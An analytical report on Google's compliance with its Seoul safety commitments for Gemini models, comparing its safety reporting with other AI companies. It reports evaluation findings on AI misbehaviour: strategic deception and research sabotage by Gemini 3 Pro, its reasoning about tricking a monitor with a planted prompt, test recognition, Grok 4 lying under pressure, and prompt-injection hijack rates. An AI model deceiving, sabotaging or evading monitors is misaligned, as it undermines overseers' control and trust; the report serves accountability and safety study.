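PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of Commitment I, because the first safety report came almost a month after release and did not mention external testing. This is weak evidence, because the commitment is about assessing risks, not publishing the assessment, and a company can test a model thoroughly without reporting it. Google said it had tested the model before release. If it did, and the tests covered severe risks, it did what the first sentence of the commitment requires.

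Some doubt remains, because Google did not date its severe-risk tests of Gemini 2.5 and may have relied partly on its results for Gemini 2.0. It is debatable whether a forecast from an older model counts as assessing "the risks posed by" the new one. A strict reader would say it doesn't, since the new model might have unexpected capabilities. A more lenient reader would say it does, since Google knew roughly how much more capable the new model was. That reader would add that the forecast proved correct, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical capability level.

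The charge about outside evaluations looked stronger once Google admitted that UK AISI had received the model only after its release. But the commitments say that companies *will* assess risks, and only that they *should* consider the results of "internal and external evaluations as appropriate". PauseAI's quotation replaces "internal and" with an ellipsis, which makes the commitment look firmer than it is. Under the full wording, Google could argue that its internal evaluations were the appropriate ones in this case.

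UK AISI also has a weaker claim on Google than the letter suggests. The commitment gives as examples independent evaluators, a company's home government, and other bodies that its government considers appropriate. Google's home government is the United States, where it has its headquarters. The UK government's press release confuses this a little by listing the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", since DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the Seoul text lists only Google, so UK AISI would most naturally fall under the third example.

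Google may also have made a separate promise to Britain in the 2023 agreement on pre-release testing that Computer Weekly described. Sunak announced the agreement at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, but its exact terms never became public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke them.

The words "as appropriate" can't excuse every omission, though. Google considered Gemini 2.5 Pro its most capable model and was about to offer it to hundreds of millions of people, and UK AISI had already tested earlier generations of Gemini. It is hard to think of a case where an outside evaluation before release would be appropriate if it wasn't here. Google did not clearly break the letter of commitment I, but it broke the spirit if the private testers it named in August did not have the model before launch. If they did have it, Google acted in the spirit of the commitment even without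 UK AISI.

### Silence about government testers

Nolan, TIME and most of the later debate focused on the late report, and Commitment VIII received less attention. But the letter to Hassabis cites paragraph VIII in its opening lines, and Google's position is weakest on this commitment.

Commitment VIII is a promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a company's models. A company that has let no government assess its model can keep the promise simply by saying so. The exceptions in commitment VII cover only openness about commitments I to VI, so the Seoul text doesn't let a company withhold this explanation as commercially sensitive.

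In April 2025, when Google did not answer Fortune's question about government testing, Nolan and Kahn wrote that the company was "potentially in violation" of its commitment. PauseAI later wrote that Google had "explicitly violated" it.

Google could offer three defences:

- The commitment has no deadline, and Google did tell TIME about UK AISI in August.
- The signatories promised to explain how outsiders assess their "models and systems" in general, so they may not owe an answer for each model.
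- Nothing in the commitment obliges a company to name its testers, and Google had mentioned "third party external testers" in its update of 28 April.

The third defence is sound but limited. PauseAI's complaint that Google kept its private testers anonymous has little basis in the commitment's wording, though names would have been useful. But readers of the April update still would not have known whether any government was involved, and governments are the commitment's first example of outsiders.

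The second is possible but strained. Google had let UK AISI test earlier models, so a general description of its practice might have led people to wrongly assume that the institute had also tested this one before release. If the practice changes from model to model, a general description doesn't explain it.

The lack of a deadline also helps Google less here than with the test results. A long report takes time to write, but Google could have answered Fortune in a sentence, even if the answer in April was "not yet". A company that promises to explain something and then doesn't answer a reporter's direct question about it is not keeping its promise, so Google's silence from April to late August was a clear breach of commitment VIII.

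The harm was modest, and Google's answer in August repaired much of it. But Fortune had also asked about the American institute, part of Google's home government, and Google did not mention the institute in its reply to TIME.

When the letter came out, a commentator on AI safety argued online that Google had not necessarily broken any commitment, since none required it to publish at launch. After another commenter replied with PauseAI's case about external testing and the unanswered questions, the first agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the commitments for Gemini 2.5, but suggested that these particular commitments might not matter much.

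### Whether reports should be due on launch day

Even people who think Google broke its word disagree about whether it should have to publish a full report on the day of release. Opponents of such a rule mainly worry that safety staff would rush their work to meet a launch date chosen to suit the market. They would prefer a good report a month later to a poor one on the day.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of future, more general AI, went further in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, saying that people worried about AI put too much weight on testing before release. He was speaking generally, not about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and he stressed that the opinions were his alone, according to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the podcast.

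Shah argues that AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with the computing power and labour that go into them, so a company can estimate how capable its next model will be. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, because small changes late in training can alter it greatly. Google therefore tests each model before launch for present-day harms, such as helping someone to write a suicide note or inciting violence, and Shah said it would not launch a model if the results were bad enough.

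This is a reasonable case for testing severe risks at intervals instead of before every release. It would also explain why Google was comfortable relying on its tests of Gemini 2.0. But it concerns when to test, and most of the complaints in 2025 were about when to publish. By its own account, Google had finished testing before the launch, so it could have posted a table of scores in March and the details later.

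Shah also opposes firm commitments in general, because researchers keep changing their minds about which safety measures work. For example, he said, many researchers thought some years ago that adding AI safety research to a model's training data would help the model assist with such research. Now the prevailing opinion is closer to the opposite, partly because a badly behaved model could use the material to learn how its developers plan to restrain it. A company that had committed to adding the data would be bound to a bad policy.

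That is a good reason not to promise a particular technique, but a much weaker reason not to promise a publication date, since a company can meet a deadline whichever tests it runs. The Seoul signatories had already agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publicly explain the changes and their reasons.

Another objection is that public release is the wrong moment to focus on, since a company may already have used the model internally for some time, perhaps to speed up its own AI research. An early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, regrets that the signatories promised nothing about such internal use. If the most serious risks do arise inside the company, however, outsiders need information before launch, and a report published a month after launch is even less useful to them than one published on the day.

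A short, fixed deadline after release seems the best compromise. Google could have stated one when it signed, or promised to test its most powerful model every few months and publish each round, whatever it was launching at the time. With a one-month limit, the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been on time. The results on dangerous capabilities would have been three days late counting from 25 March, when subscribers got the model, but a day early counting from 29 March, when Google opened it to everyone. A deadline would therefore need to define release as well as set the number of days.

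## What Google has published since: the documents compared

Google never wrote a publication deadline into its framework. But from August 2025, it usually published safety results, including unfavorable ones, on the day it released a major model. The improvement has been uneven, and it is unclear whether it has continued with the latest Gemini 4 models.

The table shows how long each model's documentation was delayed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison. The last two rows are based on Google's index of model cards and the table of contents of the Argon report. A dash marks anything missing from these sources.

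| Model | First public access | First safety results | Delay in days | Length | Severe-risk results | Outside testers named | Government role stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 (34 for severe risks) | Card of 7 pages, later 17; technical report of over 40 | Four areas | Only to TIME, in August 2025 | Only to TIME, in August 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 0 | Card of 20 pages | Four areas | No | No |
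| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | Card of 8 pages; FSF report of 25 | Five areas | Only outside the report | Only outside the report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | Card of 9 pages | Five areas, in brief | No | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | By 19 May 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected users only | By 13 October 2026 | At most 13, from the restricted release | Report of at least 92 pages | Four areas | – | – |

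Google DeepMind lists only one date for each card, either its publication or its latest update. A card may have first come out before its listed date but not after it. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore had cards by launch day, and Argon's card came out at most 13 days after launch.

In April 2025 Google announced Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its smaller and cheaper models, without a report. The index now has cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, all dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. Google seems to have made cards a routine part of Flash launches, although the index can't show whether each one was ready on launch day.

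The index also has separate cards for versions that generate images, handle speech or operate a computer. Kevin Bankston had objected to one report per model family, and Google has moved towards what he wanted on this point.

### Deep Think and the first same-day results

In June 2025 Google declared the Gemini 2.5 models generally available and published the technical report it had promised in April. Complaints about detail continued. In July, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of AI agents, notes that Google mentioned outside red-teamers for the Gemini app without naming them.

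Google did better with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that works on several hypotheses at once before it answers. It released Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 1 August 2025 and published a 20-page card the same day. The card's main finding was that Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and Google could not yet rule out that the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL). The public had waited 34 days to learn that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed a threshold.

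Google DeepMind explained in the card how it reached this judgment. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios, asking at each stage what someone with few resources would need. They then estimated how much the model would raise such a person's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that the model helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. Before launch, Google therefore blocked dangerous answers, had software and then people review suspicious use, and prepared to close abusers' accounts. Its internal council also reviewed a safety case.

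Google published the Deep Think card on launch day, before the outside testers had finished. Google had only their interim results on CBRN and cyber risks, and their tests for deception were still under way. People who oppose launch-day deadlines had predicted this sort of gap. A company can easily close it by updating the card when the results arrive, but in November 2026 the index still gave 1 August 2025 as the card's latest date. Google announced the final finding, that Deep Think had not reached the CCL, in a single sentence of the Gemini 3 Pro safety report, so a customer who relied on Deep Think's own card would not have seen it.

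### How the CBRN threshold moved

Google published version 3 of the Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, between these two models, and it redefined several CCLs. The table paraphrases three of them, taking the older definitions from the Deep Think card and the newer ones from the Gemini 3 Pro report.

| Area | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | The model significantly assists an actor with few resources, who becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
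| Cyber attacks | The model cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Faster AI research | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | AI progress speeds up substantially from historical rates |

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, described the new definitions as sharper because they pick out the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. That is true in one way, because expected harm is closer to what the public cares about than a model's technical knowledge. Expected harm depends on both the likelihood and the severity of an attack. The new CBRN definition also covers better-equipped attackers than the old one did.

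But two of the three definitions no longer include numbers. With the old ones, an outside expert could have argued that a model had cut the cost of an attack tenfold, and Google would have had to answer with its own figure. It is much harder to hold a company to "severe scale", so although the new definitions may guide Google's own experts better, they may be less useful to everyone else.

The revision mattered immediately, because Gemini 3 Pro fell below the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed three months earlier. Yet Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro clearly beat Deep Think on a test about planning gene-cloning experiments and did about as well at troubleshooting virology protocols. Gemini 3 Pro also has a Deep Think mode, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that severe-risk tests in that mode gave consistent results. The difference must therefore come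 from the definition, the position of the threshold or the way Google weighed the evidence, rather than from a weaker model.

Google arguably weighed the evidence better the second time. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved attackers time by summarising public information, but left out details they would need. Google also drew on early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices tried laboratory tasks with either AI models (including Gemini 2.5 Pro) or the internet alone. It gave no figures from the trial. But in a randomised trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues found that AI help made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). If written advice helps so little in the laboratory, a threshold based mainly on knowledge was probably too low.

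Novices are the easiest case, but the new definition also covers attackers with moderate resources. Google's outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training, but gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes set them back. A trial with trained participants would provide more evidence about the attackers Google added to the definition.

In the report, Google didn't grade Deep Think under the new rules or Gemini 3 Pro under the old ones, though either would have removed most of the doubt. But it kept its CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so the change probably didn't expose anyone to more danger.

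In April 2026, version 3.1 restored some coverage of lower capability levels by adding tracked capability levels, one for CBRN attacks and one for AI that might escape human control. Google DeepMind had previously labeled the loss-of-control level a CCL, but had called it exploratory and attached no rules to it. It is now only a tracked level, but a model that reaches it triggers periodic risk assessments, which also cover Google's internal use of the model.

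Version 3.1 also adds the option of moving an alert threshold when a model is still far from the CCL. In version 3.0, Google's example of a suitable response was to add further tests. There can be good reasons to move a threshold, but a company that moves its own thresholds should publish the old and new ones side by side.

### What readers can check in the Gemini 3 Pro report

The FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro was the first that Google published as a separate document. The report and the eight-page model card total 33 pages, about twice as many as the longest model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

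The Gemini 3 Pro report's best-known result is that the model solved 11 of the 12 hardest hacking challenges in the first set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Part of that increase may come from the testing, because Google let Gemini 3 Pro take more steps and gave it tools that earlier models had lacked, including web search and a way to read long files. Google disclosed this in an appendix and warned against a strict comparison. Giving the model better tools is sensible, since attackers will also give it the best tools they can, but it makes the trend across models harder to interpret. The earlier figures had also changed. In August, Google reported that Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 challenges, and in November it credited the Gemini 2.5 models with 6.

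The 13 simulated attacks matter more than the 12 challenges, because a model that has solved 11 of the challenges has little room left to improve on them. Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on the attacks is reassuring, but it doesn't show how far the model got in each one. A model would score zero whether it failed at the first step of every attack or the last, but one that failed at the last step might reach the CCL with one more round of training. Google wrote that it hoped to give more details of these tests later.

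Google also described a study of manipulation in enough detail for others to repeat it. It recruited 610 people online. Some talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative techniques, while the others read flashcards with arguments for or against. Google measured how far each person's opinion shifted and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly better at changing minds. On most measures, both models had more effect than the flashcards.

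Google concluded that these results were not near the alert threshold but did not state in the text how strong an effect would have reached it. It did the same for the tests of AI research skills. Readers can see the scores but have to trust Google on how far they are from the threshold.

The work of outside testers is the part of the report that bears most directly on the letter to Hassabis. Google wrote that the testers chose their own methods and that it used their findings when it decided whether the model had reached a CCL. Some of these findings were uncomfortable:

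- On radiological and nuclear risks, testers rated the potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest grade on a scale of four.
- Testers found Gemini 3 Pro better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not succeed consistently at complex sabotage.
- In certain limited circumstances, the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception".

Google included these, which suggests it wanted more than praise from its testers. Still, it wrote every summary itself and repeatedly said the outside results were consistent with its own, so readers can't tell whether the testers would have described their results the same way.

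The testers also examined a similar but earlier version of the model than the one Google released. Google ran some of its own tests on an earlier version too, including the full set on CBRN risks. The outside testers must therefore have had the model before launch, early enough for Google to consider their findings. This is an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which UK AISI received only after its release.

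Google defended the use of the earlier version by explaining that the final one showed no material change in capability. That is a fair answer for hacking or biology, where the tests measure what a model can do. It is weaker for deception, which also depends on what a model tends to do, because late training can change those tendencies a good deal, as Rohin Shah acknowledged in his interview. The final Gemini 3 Pro may be more or less deceptive than the version the testers saw, and a capability test would not reveal which. This doesn't affect Google's argument that severe harm was very unlikely, which rests on the model's poor scores for stealth and situational awareness.

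In another appendix, Google published passages from the model's written reasoning in which it identified its environment as artificial. In one test, which instructed it to evade a monitor, the model considered whether it could trick the reviewer with a planted prompt. In another case, it wrote "My trust in reality is fading" when faced with what seemed an impossible situation. Models that recognise a test might deliberately do badly to appear harmless. Google looked for examples of this and found none, but it presented the work as early. The critics' published demands had not included this material, which is among the most useful in the report for other researchers.

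The model card improved too, but by less. Google now compared Gemini 3 Pro's content safety with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it replaced, rather than with a model two generations back, and marked the results that had got worse. Violations of its content rules fell by 10.4 percent for text and rose by 3.1 percent for images. Google's staff reviewed the flagged material and found that the worse results were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious.

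### The testers' names and the agreement with UK AISI

Google had named testers of Gemini 3 before the December post by Isaac and Larter. Its launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025), mentioned early access for UK AISI and independent assessments by the same three companies, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

Under the December agreement, Google and UK AISI planned to study how AI systems might harm people's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly, simulate the effects of AI on work and the economy, and publish jointly. This research may well do more for safety in the long run than another round of tests, but it doesn't replace disclosure. The announcement omits which models UK AISI had tested, when it tested them and what it found. Isaac and Larter mention tests of Gemini 3 only when discussing the private companies.

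These names also can't be matched with the findings. Nothing in the report confirms who found the "substantial propensity for strategic deception", though a reader might guess Apollo Research, which is known for work on deceptive AI. Google's list ends with "and more", so there may be other testers it doesn't name.

A tester might want discretion because it fears harassment or wants to keep its methods from people who would train a model to pass its tests. Neither reason fits well here, since Google had already advertised the companies' involvement. The reader of Zvi's blog who wanted named testers to confirm Google's account suggested that they do so on launch day and publish more careful reports later. That would require almost nothing of Google and would not delay a release.

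### A brief card for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google published a model card when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, but went back to a much shorter format. The results on severe risks fill about two pages. Google refers readers to the FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro, an older and weaker model, for details of its tests and safeguards.

Google DeepMind wrote that it had carried out a full evaluation, but it chose to publish a summary of the results. A summary would have been reasonable if Google had tested only lightly. Under its framework, a new version of an existing model needs another full assessment only if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for releasing it.

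The summary gives the least detail on cyber, where readers most needed numbers. Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the cyber alert threshold, and Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was even better at hacking but gave no score. The 13 simulated attacks were the only published test with much room left to measure progress, and the card doesn't report how many of them the new model completed. Google stated that the model remained below the CCL but didn't provide the kind of evidence it had offered in November.

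Google was more exact about areas further from danger. On a set of AI research tasks, the model's average score was 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 matches a human expert's solution. In one task, it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the human solution. Google also reported that the model succeeded almost every time at three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. These tests measure whether a model understands and can change the conditions under which it works. Google gave this improvement only one sentence. Going from unreliable to nearly perfect within three months deserves more, even if the model's inconsistency elsewhere kept it below the alert threshold.

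The card doesn't mention outside testers. Google may have used them, as it did for the previous two models in the table, but it neither reported their findings nor said there were none. It had given this information three months earlier, so leaving it out is a step backwards.

Google can fairly reply that a company that issues a new model every few weeks can't write 25 pages about each one. A shorter update would be enough if it included the few numbers that had changed and were closest to a threshold. The February card has room for them, because several of its nine pages consist largely of references to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

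### Gemini 4

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon before publishing its account of the model's safety, reversing the usual order. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported its launch on 30 September 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described the first users as a select group of trusted defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google published its safety account, Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on 13 October.

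Outsiders used the model for up to 13 days before the report appeared. The situation was very different from March 2025, because Google had chosen the users and they wanted the model to find and repair weaknesses in software. But their version lacked the usual guardrails, so it was important that Google vet them carefully. The report discusses the programme, but neither the users nor the public had that account on the first day.

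Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is by far the longest document in the table. Its contents list runs to page 92 at least, and the headings show where the extra pages went:

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| CBRN risks | 21–32 |
| Cyber attacks | 33–39 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40–54 |
| Tests of safeguards against misuse | 55–62 |
| Loss of control, including AI research | 63 to at least 92 |

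The section on safeguards fills an important gap, because once a model can do harm, its safety depends mainly on whether its safeguards work. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google described its protections and said that red teams continually tested them, but gave no results. The Argon document has separate headings on how many kinds of dangerous request the safeguards cover and how well they withstand attempts to get around them, in both cyber and chemical or biological cases.

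Google also gives about thirty pages to loss of control, which was a short exploratory part of the Gemini 3 Pro report. It sets out the key assumptions behind its overall judgment in about three pages, which is useful because critics can then challenge a ​particular assumption. In two consecutive headings, Google states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company and that AI is automating parts of the work while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

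Coverage of outside testing has grown much less. It has headings in the general overview and under CBRN risks, cyber attacks and manipulation, each covering about a page. Most of the additional length therefore comes from Google's assessment of its own model. The parts of the loss-of-control chapter that assess capability levels have no heading for outside testers, although Google may cover them elsewhere. The headings don't show whether Google named the testers this time. If it didn't, the longer report doesn't resolve the critics' complaint.

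Argon's report alone doesn't settle what Google's practice is, because another model followed so soon. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google released Neon on 18 November and that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. On 23 November, Google's index had no card for Neon or for two other Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Hydrogen.

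The missing entries don't prove that no documents existed. Google might have published them on another page, added the models to an existing report, or been slow to update the index. Carbon is also a special case because only selected users had access to it when Artificial Analysis ranked it first in late October.

Google had listed cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro by the day of release, and it was still maintaining the index on 5 November, when it updated another model's card. If the public could use Neon from 18 November and no safety results were available anywhere, Google had gone five days without them by 23 November, its first such delay for a leading model since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a short delay would matter, because critics had asked for a fixed rule out of concern that a good habit can fail when a company is releasing models in a hurry.

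### The letter's three demands

The parliamentarians' first request was that Google treat any publicly accessible model as deployed. Google's framework comes close to doing so. Version 3.0 provided for a risk assessment "for the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, and version 3.1 specified that the assessment comes before that deployment. Version 3.1 also lists a release to a few trusted testers as an example of a low-risk external deployment, which Google DeepMind's governance body may exempt from the assessment. If a release to a few testers is an external deployment, a free release to everybody must be one too, whatever Google calls it.

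Under this wording, Google could not launch a new frontier model as "experimental" and argue that its own testing rules did not yet apply. That goes further than the letter in one respect, since it covers some releases that the public can't use. But the rule governs testing and does not require Google to publish the results when deployment begins, so it meets only half of the demand's purpose. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was mainly about publication.

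Google has not promised a specific timeline for safety reports, which was the second demand, but it has cut the delay from 22 days to none for Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because these releases spanned more than six months and one came with an awkward result. Prompt reports are more useful to users than a promise that Google doesn't keep. But the uncertainty over Neon shows the limits of an unwritten practice. A published timeline would let anyone check whether Google was late, and by how much, instead of having to work out from an index whether it even intended to publish.

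Google's record is weakest on the third demand, which was for the names of the government agencies and independent organisations that test each model, with exact dates. Google met much of this demand for Gemini 3 by voluntarily naming UK AISI and three companies, but its list was incomplete and it gave no dates. Three months later, it published nothing about outside testers in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both versions of the framework state only that Google "may engage" outside parties, including governments, where appropriate. To meet the demand in full, Google would need to add one line per tester to each safety report, with the tester's name, the version tested and the dates. For Gemini 3 Pro, it has already published the names in one place and a description of the version in another.

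## How Google compares with other AI companies

Late or thin safety reports were common in 2025. OpenAI, xAI and Meta each released at least one prominent model or product that year with little public information about its safety. Google's lapse looks less exceptional beside theirs. What each company did next helps show whether Google belongs in the middle of the group.

### Lapses at OpenAI, xAI and Meta

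OpenAI's lapse is the closest match to Google's. In February 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. It published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. TIME quotes OpenAI as saying it had done "rigorous safety testing". Google gave almost the same answer in August, and OpenAI's answer explains the delay no better than Google's does.

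By the time TIME wrote about the letter to Hassabis, OpenAI had published same-day reports for GPT-5 and other recent launches, but it published no safety report for GPT-4.1. According to Nolan, OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The White House commitments lend some support to this reason, though not to Google's "experimental" label, since they cover only models beyond the industry frontier. Still, both companies used their own categories to decide what to disclose, and Google did eventually document its model.

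xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for it, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have put it online some time after the date on its first page. Even if the date is right, the public probably waited between three and seven weeks. TIME's article includes no reply from xAI.

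The Grok 4 card has seven pages of text, about as many as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is more informative. Google had given five changes relative to an old model, while xAI gave actual scores, some of them next to human scores. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 got 60 to 71 percent of the questions right, depending on the version, and human experts got 22 percent. xAI also reported that the model lied in 43 percent of cases on a test that puts it under pressure to contradict its own beliefs. The card has large gaps, since xAI did not test for radiological or nuclear risks and reported nothing on AI research skills. Google's 17-page update, published 12 days after its first card, covered far more. But for those 12 days Google's documentation was worse than what xAI later produced, although most people would have expected Google's to be better.

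xAI has kept roughly the same format. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, is no longer than its predecessor but adds an automated audit, in which software invents situations that tempt the model to sabotage its users or flatter their delusions. xAI also let outside testers examine an early version for deception. It neither named them nor reported what they found, whereas Google had at least summarised its anonymous testers' findings for Gemini 3 Pro.

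Readers also have to compare the two Grok cards themselves to notice one of the worst results, although xAI set the models side by side for many other tests. On a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads, attackers hijacked Grok 4 in 2 percent of cases and Grok 4.20 in 33 percent. The conditions may have differed, because Grok 4 had a protective warning in its instructions, but xAI doesn't explain the gap.

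Meta was criticised for publishing too little detail rather than for publishing late. Nolan judged its model card for Llama 4 about as brief and limited as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety researchers criticised it too. Nolan reports no answer from Meta. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, found that Meta's practice had since improved somewhat. They credited it with more internal and external tests and a more detailed safety framework, but noted that it had left out tests for manipulation and had not disclosed its risk thresholds.

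### Anthropic and the question of outside testers

Google and OpenAI both went from a three-week delay to same-day safety reports within roughly half a year. They differ more clearly in what they disclose about outside testing. Anthropic is also a useful comparison here because it usually publishes a long system card with each major model.

In the winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute compared how companies had used outside testers, based on the companies' documents and survey answers.

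| Model | Outside testers named | Longest access before release | Whether testers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Not given | After company review |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine, including UK AISI and its American counterpart | Two to three weeks | Freely for tests of the released model, otherwise after review |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None | Three to five weeks | Not given |
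| Grok 4 (xAI) | None | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | No outside testing mentioned | – | – |

Google, like xAI, did not name its testers. OpenAI named its testers and listed what each had examined, such as biological risks or covert and deceptive behaviour. One of them, METR, published its own full report on GPT-5. Except for exact dates, OpenAI disclosed roughly what the parliamentarians had asked of Google, which suggests that such disclosure was practical. Anthropic did give a date, 22 September 2025, for UK AISI's access to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

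Google gave its testers longer access than OpenAI did, but the version it mentioned to the institute, "Preview 05-06", dates from May, six weeks after the public launch on 25 March. If the testers' three to five weeks of access came just before that version's release, the public was already using an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole time. The survey answers therefore don't show that anyone outside Google tested the model before the launch.

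Named testers are not necessarily independent. Google pays its testers for their time, as many companies do. OpenAI's list includes a team from Microsoft, one of its largest investors. OpenAI also has the final say over which excerpts from testers' reports go into its system cards, and it told the institute that outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was already in broad use inside the company. The reviewers for the 2026 edition criticized Anthropic for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". On this subject, Google trailed companies that were also some way short of good practice.

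### Google's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades all five companies in an index it publishes twice a year. Its staff gather public documents, news reports and benchmark results, add the answers to a 35-question survey, and sort the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then grade the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. Each expert grades only some of the domains and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is the average of the six domain grades.

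A second rating covers all five companies but measures only transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, from training data sources to whistleblower policy. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed in 89 percent of cases, and the companies could then contest the results. Aigazine, a news site, lists most of the companies' scores.

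| Company | Safety grade, winter 2025 | Safety grade, summer 2026 | Transparency score, 2025 (of 100) | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 46 | −5 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | 35 | −14 |
| Google | C | C (2.01) | 41 | −6 |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | 31 | −29 |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 14 | First scored in 2025 |

Google ranked third in both editions of the safety index and fifth of 13 companies on transparency. Its overall safety score in 2026 was 2.01 (4.0 is an A), halfway between Anthropic's score and Meta's. But that score also covers many issues that critics of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release never raised, such as military contracts and lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

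Google ranks nearer the top on the subjects its critics raised. The experts gave it a C+ for risk assessment, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a B− for information sharing, level with OpenAI and behind Anthropic's B+. They found its model cards slightly less detailed than those of the two leaders and far more detailed than everyone else's. Its C− for governance and accountability and its D for existential safety lower its overall grade, though no company got more than a D+ for existential safety.

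Surprisingly, Google's grade did not rise between the two editions. In the winter edition, the institute still based its assessment of Google's external testing on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the institute's next deadline, in June 2026, Google had published the much fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro and named some of its testers. Part of the explanation may be that letter grades are coarse and that reporting counts in only some of the domains.

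The experts also had a new complaint, that Google had effectively voided a promise in earlier versions of its safety framework to pause development. They made similar complaints about Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. This means Google's reports became more detailed while one of its more demanding promises became weaker.

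Google ranks above OpenAI in the transparency index, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety tests. Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. IBM scored highest, with 95, though few people would call it the leader in AI safety.

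### How the ratings can mislead

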